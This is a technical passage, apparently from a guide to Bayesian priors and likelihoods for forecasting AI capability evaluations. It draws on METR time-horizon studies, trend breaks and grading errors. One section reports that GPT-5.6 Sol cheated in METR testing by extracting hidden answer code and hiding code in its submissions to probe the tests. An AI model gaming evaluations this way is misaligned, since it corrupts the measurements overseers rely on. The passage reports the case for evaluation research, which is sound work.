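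Here $x_j$ can be the release date, the position in the release order, or the logarithm of the compute used in training. Dates are easy to find and work better than release order when releases are irregularly spaced. Using compute lets the forecast respond when a developer trains an unusually large or small system, but developers often don't disclose it. Date and compute tend to rise together, so it's impossible to tell from six systems which of them matters. A model based on date and one based on compute will then give similar forecasts for an ordinary next release, but different forecasts for a release whose training compute departs from the usual trend.

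A random walk with drift lets the level itself wander:

$$\mu_t=\mu_{t-1}+\delta+\omega_t,\qquad \omega_t\sim\text{Normal}(0,q)$$

The drift $\delta$ is the average gain per release, and the step variance $q$ measures how much actual gains vary around it. Suppose the seventh system turns out much stronger than expected. The regression treats the surplus as a one-off, so it predicts that the eighth system will fall back to the trend line. The random walk instead predicts that the eighth will improve on the seventh's higher level by the usual gain.

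Discounting by age keeps the Beta-binomial arithmetic and gives older records less weight. With a discount factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and observed rates $r_1$ to $r_6$, the prior mean is

$$m=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{6}\lambda^{6-j}r_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{6}\lambda^{6-j}}.$$

If each release counts for half as much as the next, the prior mean in the example is 0.53. With a prior weight of 18 runs, the posterior mean is 0.62 and the probability of exceeding the threshold is about 61%. This is better than ignoring the order of the releases, but no discount factor can bring the prior mean above 0.60, the highest rate observed so far. Discounting therefore suits a population that drifts in no particular direction, but if every release improves on the last, the prior mean will tend to be too low.

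Change-point models allow the trend itself to break at some release $c$:

$$\eta_t=\alpha+\beta t+\kappa\,\mathbf{1}[t\ge c]+\gamma\max(0,\,t-c)+\varepsilon_t$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[t\ge c]$ equals one from release $c$ onwards and zero before it, so $\kappa$ is a sudden jump in level, while $\gamma$ is a lasting change in slope. The evaluator gives $c$, $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ priors and averages over them. Six points are rarely enough to tell whether a past break was a jump or a change in slope. They contain no information about a break that hasn't happened yet, so the evaluator has to state the probability of a break at each release. If that probability is 10%, the old trend has a 90% chance of lasting to the next system, but only a 66% chance of lasting through the next four.

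A break in the trend right after system 6 would affect later forecasts more than the next one. The next system's rate would be about 0.60 if progress stopped and about 0.74 if the slope doubled, both within 0.07 of the original forecast. Four releases ahead, the forecasts would be 0.60 with no progress, 0.84 on the old line and 0.94 with the doubled slope.

### Forecast variance and prior weight

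For the random walk, the variance of a forecast made $h$ releases ahead is

$$V(h)=\text{Var}(\mu_6)+2h\,\text{Cov}(\mu_6,\delta)+h^2\,\text{Var}(\delta)+hq.$$

The first term is uncertainty about the current level. The variance from uncertainty about the drift grows with the square of the number of releases ahead, because an error in the average gain repeats at every release. Each random step adds $q$ to the variance.

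A forecast in log-odds with variance $V$ and a predicted rate of $m$ corresponds roughly to a Beta prior with weight

$$k\approx\frac{1}{V\,m(1-m)}.$$

The table gives the results of both formulas for the six old systems, assuming flat priors on the starting level and the drift. The forecast is about 0.67 one release ahead and 0.84 four releases ahead, almost regardless of the step variance.

| Standard deviation of a step, $\sqrt{q}$ | Variance, 1 ahead | Prior weight, 1 ahead | Variance, 4 ahead | Prior weight, 4 ahead |
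|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.092 | 49 | 0.31 | 24 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 22 | 0.92 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 11 | 2.1 | 3 to 4 |

Beta(12, 6) corresponds to a step standard deviation of about 0.35. With an average gain of 0.30, roughly one release in five would then fail to improve on its predecessor. An evaluator who finds that too pessimistic can justify a heavier prior, and one who has seen larger jumps on similar benchmarks should use a lighter one.

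The six results are little help in choosing the step variance. Because they are invented, they lie even closer to a straight line than they normally would with sampling noise alone, so the best-fitting value is zero. Using that estimate would produce a very confident prior from six points. Records of how much successive releases differed on other benchmarks would be a better source, for the same reason that they help with the between-system variance.

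None of these weights include uncertainty about the shape of the trend. Suppose the evaluator lets the line bend by adding a squared term with a flat prior on its size. For the next release, the 95% interval for the trend widens from 0.54–0.78 to 0.40–0.84. Four releases ahead, it widens from 0.67–0.93 to 0.07–0.99. So if the trend can bend freely, the old results still help predict the next system's result but are almost no help four releases ahead. Any narrower interval that far ahead depends on an assumption about curvature.

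### Measured trends that changed

Breaks in capability trends are common enough to plan for. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. UK AISI first estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every 8 months, then revised this to 4.7 months, and newer systems exceeded the faster trend too. Over one year, the first rate implies growth by a factor of 2.8 and the second by a factor of 5.9, so an evaluator whose prior relied on the first estimate would have expected less than half the task length that the second predicts.

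METR's estimate of the doubling time for the 50% time horizon depends heavily on the start date. On the larger set of tasks that METR adopted in January 2026, the doubling time was 196 days over the full series from 2019, 131 days on data since 2023 and 89 days on data since 2024. Choosing a start date amounts to choosing a change point, and a later start leaves fewer systems to estimate from. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the estimate since 2023, but no interval for the estimate since 2024.

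Some of this change came from the new test suite. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, so replacing the suite made estimated progress about a fifth faster even though the AI systems were the same. The estimated horizon for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. An evaluator who combined old-suite results for early systems with new-suite results for later ones would get a trend that matches neither suite. The horizon would grow 38-fold from that version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 34-fold on the old suite and 89-fold on the new one.

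The scale may also contribute. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated the difficulty of each task instead of assuming that it rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Estimated difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and the relationship was close to linear elsewhere. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

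This matters for dating the break. On METR's new suite, GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 60 minutes, so the leading systems crossed the whole flat stretch during the years when growth appeared to speed up. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but their result suggests that log time is a poor scale for a random walk. An evaluator can avoid the problem by fitting the trend to estimated ability and then converting the forecast to hours.

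Errors in the human times affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that no human had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An evaluator can therefore use METR's doubling time as a prior with more confidence than its horizons. METR's more capable human testers may have attempted the harder tasks, which could still affect the doubling time but has not been tested.

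### Later readings

Early in 2026, several people considered whether AI progress had accelerated again. A METR forecaster wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the trend from 2019 through 2025 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecasts made in January already seemed much too conservative a month later. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, was more doubtful, because the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration could be noise. *METR Time Horizons* accepted that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute spending and could no longer grow so quickly.

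*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's task suite. Near such a ceiling, steady, faster and slower trends can all produce similar scores, so the evaluator should raise the model's sampling variance for the newest systems. Otherwise, the evaluator will mistake the limits of the test for a change in the systems.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Performance was weaker on tasks that required judgement. METR staff asked AI systems to design new evaluations and considered none of the results useful.

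The strongest evidence of a recent break concerns one developer, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data. According to the report, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models' scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's broader estimate, which allows for more than sampling error, was about twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

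Whether that looks like a jump or a bend depends on which systems the record includes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single step at Claude Mythos, with the same slope before and after. In the change-point model, that would be a positive $\kappa$ and a $\gamma$ of zero. The post argues that adding Anthropic's unreleased models rules out this reading, because those models keep improving faster than the old trend. Most outside evaluators see only the public record, so they could easily have fitted the wrong kind of break. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so others cannot fit the trend themselves.

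There are reasons not to use the 1.9 unadjusted in a prior. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports caveats from METR, including that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, part of the acceleration is a return to normal. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, so Anthropic's slope overstates the change at the frontier.

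The cause of the acceleration matters to an evaluator choosing between date and compute as the predictor. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and it attributed most of it to AI systems helping with the research. If so, a regression on training compute would not have predicted the acceleration. The same post cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, a regression on total research spending would have tracked the change without a break.

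Trends also differ between kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In log-odds, these are gains of about 0.15 and 0.18 a month. By October, a prior centred on the March figure for the shorter tasks would have been too low by a factor of two. However, OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the mix of tasks may have changed along with the agents' ability.

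*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data of this kind to argue that benchmark trends exaggerate progress on real work. It estimates that AI systems reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Extrapolating from Epoch's index and METR's horizons gives values 33 and 41 times longer. It also finds that the task length for OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied. The estimated task lengths depend on several adjustments, and four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate. Still, an evaluator assessing AI on real research work should fit the trend to records of such work where they exist, even if the benchmark series is longer and smoother.

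### Four trajectories through the same data

The choice of shape, which made so much difference in the invented example, makes a similar difference with METR's data. An analysis from early 2026, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a Bayesian item response model in which each system's ability depends on its release date plus a random deviation. Each task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of its human time, also with a random deviation. Only the curve for average ability changed between the four versions:

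- A straight line in ability, which means exponential growth in the time horizon.
- A quadratic curve, in which growth accelerates.
- A power law, which can bend either way.
- A saturating curve, which levels off at a ceiling.

All four curves fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting held-out observations differed by at most about six points, and their calibration was nearly identical. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The table shows when each curve predicts a 50% time horizon of one month and one of 125 years, which some forecasts of automated coding use as a milestone.

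| Shape | One month: mean (95% interval) | 125 years: mean (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic give dates 10 months apart for the first milestone and 31 months apart for the second. The saturating curve gives no date to compare. Each interval assumes that its own curve is correct, so no single row shows the full uncertainty. The analysis also treats the human times as known exactly, which makes every interval too narrow, and it includes no test of how sensitive the results are to the priors.

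The limits of the data are even clearer in a fifth version, in which ability becomes infinite at some finite date, because the posterior for that date barely differed from the prior. The data were more informative for the power law, whose posterior gave no support to growth slower than exponential.

Someone on METR's side replied that measurements go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and suggested that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. The author then refitted all four curves to the combined old and new data, and their scores differed by only about three points. Adding the older systems introduced a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well. The longer record therefore gives more evidence of a break than of any particular shape, and the author preferred to use the recent data alone.

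In its time-horizon tracker, METR also defends its exponential trend. For systems released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. METR rejects a curve with a ceiling because growth has shown no sign of slowing and because small changes in early data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. But the linear fit that METR rejected adds a constant number of minutes per year, whereas the straight line in the reanalysis is the exponential itself, so METR's result doesn't count against that line. The instability of the estimated ceiling is a good reason not to forecast with that curve, but evaluators can't conclude from it that no ceiling exists.

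The evidence from Anthropic has since made the accelerating curves more plausible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out the extreme case, in which faster research produces better systems that speed up research again. If acceleration compounds like this, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That result depends almost entirely on the assumption of compounding, and past releases provide little evidence about whether it holds. But an evaluator who fits only straight lines assigns compounding a probability of zero, which is also hard to defend.

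### The next system and one several releases away

These disagreements matter more for longer-range forecasts. METR's January estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 320 minutes. From that starting point, METR's three doubling times give the following horizons.

| Doubling time | After 3 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 7.4 hours | 37 hours |
| 131 days | 8.6 hours | 97 hours |
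| 89 days | 10.8 hours | 381 hours |

After three months, the largest forecast is 1.5 times the smallest. The starting point is more uncertain, since the upper end of its 95% interval (170 to 729 minutes) is 4.3 times the lower end. To forecast the next system, the evaluator would therefore gain more from measuring the latest one more precisely than from working out which trend is right. In the invented example, this would mean rerunning system 6 on more tasks, because the forecast starts from that system's level.

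After 18 months, the forecasts differ by a factor of ten, and measuring the latest system better would hardly reduce that difference. An evaluator planning that far ahead should average over several trend shapes and over the chance of a break in the trend, with weights stated in advance. The resulting prior will usually carry only as much information as a handful of evaluation runs. If the system doesn't exist yet, such as one a developer expects to train next year, it can't be tested, so that wide prior is the whole forecast. An evaluator who can wait can use results from each release in between to shorten the period the forecast has to cover.

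The evaluator should also state when a trend prior stops applying. Beta(12, 6) is a forecast for the seventh system only. Once that system's results are in, the eighth needs a new forecast based on all seven records, because reusing Beta(12, 6) would again ignore the trend.

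## Choosing the likelihood and what counts as a success

Every posterior so far has used the same likelihood, which treats the new runs as independent draws with one success rate and assumes that the scorer marked every run correctly. Changing the likelihood can move the probability of exceeding the threshold about as much as changing the prior did. With 14 successes in 20 runs, switching from a prior that ignored release order to one that followed the trend raised that probability from 35% to 87%.

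### Repeated attempts at the same task

Suppose the evaluator runs the new system five times on each of 20 tasks, and it succeeds in 70 of the 100 attempts. The binomial likelihood treats these attempts as independent. But a system that has solved a task four times will probably solve it a fifth time, so the fifth attempt adds little information about how the system does on other tasks.

The within-task correlation $\rho$ measures how strong this effect is. If $p_i$ is the system's probability of solving task $i$, and $\theta$ is the average of these probabilities over all tasks of that kind, then

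$$\rho=\frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{\theta(1-\theta)}.$$

The correlation is 0 if the system is equally likely to solve every task, and 1 if it always solves some tasks and never solves the rest. For the mix of easy, hard and uncertain tasks described earlier for system 6, it is 0.14/0.24, or 0.58.

With $m$ attempts at each of $n$ tasks, the observed success rate has a variance of

$$\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{nm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

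The factor in square brackets is called the design effect. Dividing the number of attempts by it gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. With five attempts at each of 20 tasks and a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 3.4, so the 100 attempts are about as informative as 29 independent runs. Even an unlimited number of attempts at the same 20 tasks would be equivalent to only $n/\rho$, or about 33, independent runs. One attempt at each of 100 different tasks would count as 100.

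A simple correction is to divide both the successes and the failures by 3.4 before adding them to the prior. The table gives the probability that the true rate exceeds 60%, with and without this correction.

| Prior | Attempts treated as independent | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 98% | 85% |
| Order ignored, Beta(7.5, 10.3) | 91% | 48% |
| Trend, Beta(12, 6) | 98% | 90% |

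If the evaluator treats the attempts as independent, all three priors give a probability above 90%, so the choice of prior hardly seems to matter. With the correction for dependence, the prior that ignores release order gives a probability below 50%. Overcounting the new runs therefore also hides how much the result depends on the prior.

The correction is for generalized accuracy. Repeated attempts are still useful for estimating benchmark accuracy on the same 20 tasks.

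### The beta-binomial likelihood

Dividing the counts is only an approximation, because it ignores how the successes are spread across tasks. The beta-binomial model gives each task its own success probability:

$$p_i\sim\text{Beta}\bigl(\theta\varphi,\,(1-\theta)\varphi\bigr),\qquad x_i\sim\text{Binomial}(m,p_i),\qquad \varphi=\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of successes in $m$ attempts at task $i$. Averaging over the unknown $p_i$ gives the likelihood for one task:

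$$P(x_i\mid\theta,\rho)=\binom{m}{x_i}\frac{B\bigl(\theta\varphi+x_i,\;(1-\theta)\varphi+m-x_i\bigr)}{B\bigl(\theta\varphi,\;(1-\theta)\varphi\bigr)}$$

The likelihood for the whole evaluation is the product of the likelihoods for the individual tasks. The check for prior-data conflict used the same formula, but there the Beta distribution described uncertainty about a system's overall rate, while here it describes real differences between tasks.

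The evaluator can roughly estimate $\rho$ by counting the tasks on which all attempts had the same outcome. With a success rate of 70% and five attempts per task, this would happen on about 17% of tasks if the attempts were independent and about 66% if their correlation were 0.6. The earlier systems' records can supply a prior for $\rho$ if they include more than one attempt per task.

In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of attempts were all successes or all failures, while a model with independent attempts predicted about 60%. They therefore used a beta-binomial likelihood, which gives less weight per attempt to tasks that a system tried many times.

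The value of $\rho$ depends on what else the statistical model accounts for, so an evaluator can't simply copy it from another analysis. Nguyen and Fithian also estimate how hard each task is, so their $\rho$ covers only the correlation that ability and difficulty don't explain. The 0.6 in the example covers all differences between tasks, because the Beta-binomial update has no term for difficulty.

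Different tasks can also be correlated. Llewellyn and colleagues tested 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks for clusters of similar prompts, using a statistic that is near 0.5 for randomly scattered prompts and approaches 1 for tightly clustered ones. All 15 scored above 0.6. On the security test mentioned earlier, they ran each prompt 25 times. Treating all of one model's results as independent gave a 95% interval whose ends both rounded to 31%, well above the estimates after grouping. The repeated attempts narrowed the interval but could not correct for an unbalanced set of prompts. The interval after grouping by text similarity, 24% to 28%, also looks too narrow, since it excludes the 20% estimated from human labels.

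### Grading errors

A grader can pass a failed attempt or fail a successful one. Let $f$ be the false-positive rate, the chance that it passes an attempt that really failed, and $g$ the false-negative rate, the chance that it fails one that really succeeded. The probability that an attempt receives a pass is then

$$\theta_{\text{pass}}=\theta(1-g)+(1-\theta)f,$$

and the likelihood of $s$ passes in $n$ runs is proportional to $\theta_{\text{pass}}^{\,s}(1-\theta_{\text{pass}})^{n-s}$. The prior still describes $\theta$, the true success rate.

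If the grader makes no mistakes, the original 14 passes in 20 runs and a flat prior give an 80% probability that the true success rate exceeds 60%. A false-positive rate of 10% lowers this probability to 68%, and a rate of 20% lowers it to 53%. If the grader instead fails 10% of real successes and makes no other mistakes, the probability rises to 92%.

From the 14 passes alone, evaluators can't tell whether the system is good or the grader is lenient. To estimate the grader's error rates, people have to mark some of the same outputs by hand, and they might need to mark more than they expect. If they examine 30 genuine failures and find that the grader passed three, a flat prior on $f$ leaves a 95% interval from about 4% to 26%. The evaluator should carry that uncertainty into the posterior instead of fixing $f$ at 10%.

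Many evaluators now use a language model to grade answers. According to the AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, some studies suggest that these graders give higher marks to longer answers and to models from their own family. The institute proposes a Bayesian regression that estimates these biases together with the evaluation result. In the simplest version, the log-odds of a pass are the sum of a term for the system being graded and a term for the type of grader. The same approach works for scores from one to ten or counts of mistakes, with a different probability distribution for each.

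Grader bias matters for priors when different graders marked the old and new results. If people graded six earlier systems and a language model graded the seventh, part of the apparent improvement could come from the change of grader. A single grader term in the regression corrects for this only if the grader's bias is the same for every system. If the language model favours systems from its own family, the regression needs a separate term for that. To estimate it, the evaluator needs outputs from several families that both people and the language model have marked.

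The formula for $\theta_{\text{pass}}$ also assumes that errors are independent. But a broken test, such as those in the SWE-bench audits, rejects the same correct solution every time, so more attempts won't average out the error.

### METR's March 2026 study

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, by Alexander Barry (METR, March 2026), examines how much the horizons depend on the statistical model. Barry varied only the likelihood and its input data, so his results show how much those choices matter in a real evaluation.

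METR's suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each system typically attempts each task eight times. If a task takes a skilled person time $t$, the model gives a system's probability of success as

$$p_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}.$$

The parameter $h$ is the 50% time horizon, since the probability is one half when $t=h$. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits both numbers separately for each system, by maximising

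$$\sum_t w_t\bigl[S_t\log p_t+(1-S_t)\log(1-p_t)\bigr],$$

where $S_t$ is the share of attempts that succeeded on a task. Because the formula uses this share instead of the number of successes, eight attempts count no more than one. That is the right treatment for a within-task correlation of 1. The weight $w_t$ is one over the square root of the size of the task's family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

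Until 3 March 2026, METR's software multiplied the sum in this formula by 10 and subtracted $\beta^2$ before maximising the result. Subtracting $\beta^2$ penalised steep slopes and pulled every slope towards zero. This is equivalent to putting a normal prior on the slope, centred on zero, the value it would have if task length made no difference to success. Nobody at METR had chosen this prior to express a belief, and Barry calls it a mistake. It made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong system, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty raised the horizons of the strongest systems. It tended to lower those of the weakest. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

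The shape of the curve had a larger effect. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. A failure with a predicted probability of one in a thousand lowers the log-likelihood about ten times as much as a failure at even odds. Fitting therefore flattens the whole curve to give failures on short tasks a higher probability, which raises the 50% horizon.

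Barry demonstrated this by taking the results for Claude Opus 4.6, then the top system by 50% horizon, and changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although the altered results were better, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve no longer had to be shallow to account for failures on short tasks. The task length at which the system was predicted to succeed 80% of the time nearly doubled, to over two hours.

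He then tried about ten alternatives. Some capped the success probability at 99.5% or used curves that allow more failures on easy tasks. Others minimised squared error, which limits the penalty for a surprising failure, or drew a smooth line through the results without assuming a formula. One used a beta-binomial likelihood with $\rho$ fixed at 0.1. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon. Estimates for other systems varied less, because METR's suite had more tasks beyond their horizons.

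To compare the methods, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted each system's results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every system did best on both measures of error. He had started by pulling each system's slope towards the average, and the predictions kept improving as he pulled harder, until all the slopes were the same. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that the shared slope beats METR's original model on 11 of their 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

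Complete pooling predicts better than estimating each slope separately, although it was a bad assumption for the success rates in the invented example. An evaluator with few runs can therefore take the slope from earlier systems and use the new runs to estimate only the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian improved the predictions further by letting all systems share one curved relationship between human time and difficulty. However, most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the curved and straight versions were nearly the same for the strongest systems.

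### The choice of tasks and their measured lengths

METR keeps most of its tasks private, but the prompts and solutions of 34 are public. Leaving these out changed most systems' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, with its horizon falling from 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks to 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones. A safety rule for systems with a horizon above eight hours, or one working day, would therefore cover it only if the public tasks were included.

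Most of this drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. On one task, the success rate rose from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6, and on three others it rose from 25% or 50% to between 86% and 100%. Anthropic said it hadn't trained Claude Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. The model also does well on other tasks that involve optimising something. Barry therefore suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

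The tasks' lengths are uncertain too. METR bases them on the times of people who completed the task or, where it has none, on a researcher's estimate. Barry calculated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. The tasks recorded as longest probably include many whose length METR overestimated, so the estimated horizons of the strongest systems are probably too high.

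To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. On private tasks only, the adjusted horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes. The adjustment is very uncertain, and he could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60% for the leading systems. It also brought the horizons from four versions of the statistical model closer together, to between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, so some of the disagreement between their curves may have come from noise in the task lengths.

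ErnestScribbler's later reanalysis included uncertainty about the human times, which widened the intervals by 14%. It also found that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons, the opposite of Barry's correction. People who fail a task might have needed longer than those who succeeded, so METR's lengths can also be too short. Until someone models both problems together, widening the likelihood is safer than shifting the horizons in either direction.

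Barry concludes that the choice of tasks matters more than the analysis. Resampling the tasks often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction, and estimates from the reasonable variations in the model mostly stayed inside the resulting intervals. The mix of tasks also matters in data from OpenAI, whose agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to serve models to users. The overall success rate would be 52% with equal numbers of monitoring and serving tasks, but 30% with nine serving tasks for every monitoring task.

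The longer tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues should help with part of the problem, because they add data beyond the leading systems' horizons, where the old curves had almost none.

### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

Before fitting any of these models, evaluators have to decide which attempts succeeded. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) reports a case where this decision affected the result more than any choice of curve. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the system exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests.

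| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. By comparison, METR's slowest and fastest doubling times led to forecasts that differed tenfold after 18 months.

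Counting cheating as failure estimates how often the system solves tasks within the rules. This may understate its ability to solve them honestly, because a system that cheated might also have been able to find an honest solution. Counting cheating as success measures how often the system gets past the scorer by any means, which matters more if the concern is systems that exploit weaknesses in their environment. Discarding these attempts assumes that, without cheating, they would have gone about as well as the rest. If a system cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve honestly, discarding those attempts makes it look too capable. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative.

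The same choice can reverse the conclusion in the invented example. Suppose three of the new system's 14 successes turn out to be cheating. With a flat prior, the probability that the true rate exceeds 60% is 31% if the evaluator counts those runs as failures, 63% if the evaluator discards them, and 80% if they still count as successes. The evaluator should choose the rule before the runs, based on what the decision is about, and apply it to the old records too. If nobody checked the six earlier systems for cheating, the prior and the new count describe different quantities.

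METR didn't consider any of its three figures robust. It relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading systems in software and research tasks. This reasoning uses a prior informally, and a rough calculation supports the conclusion. Claude Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, came out seven months before this evaluation. METR's three doubling times imply that a leading system would have a horizon of between 11 and 28 hours by the time of the evaluation, so 270 hours would be a large break from even the fastest trend.

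An evaluator can't use the trend to decide which scoring rule is right, because it comes from systems that cheated less and that METR scored under its usual rule. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a system cheats, so changing the instructions may also change the success rate.

### Two meanings of an 80% time horizon

METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, which it calculates from the same curve:

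$$h_{80}=h\left(\tfrac14\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when the slope is 1, and a tenth when the slope is 0.6, which is close to the value for Claude Opus 4.6. The 80% horizon is therefore very sensitive to the slope, which the old penalty and the failures on short tasks distorted.

People also disagree about what an 80% horizon means. It could be the task length at which an AI system has an 80% chance of solving a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it solves 80% of randomly chosen tasks. These lengths can differ because tasks that take people the same time can vary greatly in difficulty for an AI system.

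Suppose a system attempts three one-hour tasks, one of typical difficulty, one easier by 3 on the log-odds scale and one harder by 3. If its chance of success on the typical task is 80%, its chances on the other two are 99% and 17%, and the average is only 65%. The hard task lowers the average far more than the easy one raises it, because the chance of success can't exceed 100%. If its chance on the typical task is 50%, its chances on the other two are 95% and 5%, and the average is also 50%, so both definitions give the same 50% horizon.

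The reanalysis of METR's data that compared four growth curves estimated the 80% horizon under both definitions. The figures below are approximate because a METR researcher read them from a chart, and the researcher wasn't certain that they were for Claude Opus 4.5.

| 80% time horizon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis, task of typical difficulty | 21 minutes | 110 minutes |
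| METR's estimate | 15 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Reanalysis, random task | 0.8 minutes | 5 minutes |

The reanalysis first said that METR was roughly estimating success on a typical task, so its horizons greatly overstated performance on a random one. METR's researchers replied that their method was closer to the random-task definition. They fit the curve to results from all tasks of each length, easy and hard, so differences in difficulty should already make the slope shallower. The reanalysis's author accepted that the original description was wrong, but still doubted that a curve could give the random-task figure without explicitly averaging over difficulty.

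A statistician who works with METR had built a separate Bayesian model that also used the random-task definition. Its 80% horizons for recent leading systems were about twice as high as METR's. For Claude Opus 4.5, that would mean roughly 84 minutes, compared with 5 minutes in the reanalysis, even though both used the same definition.

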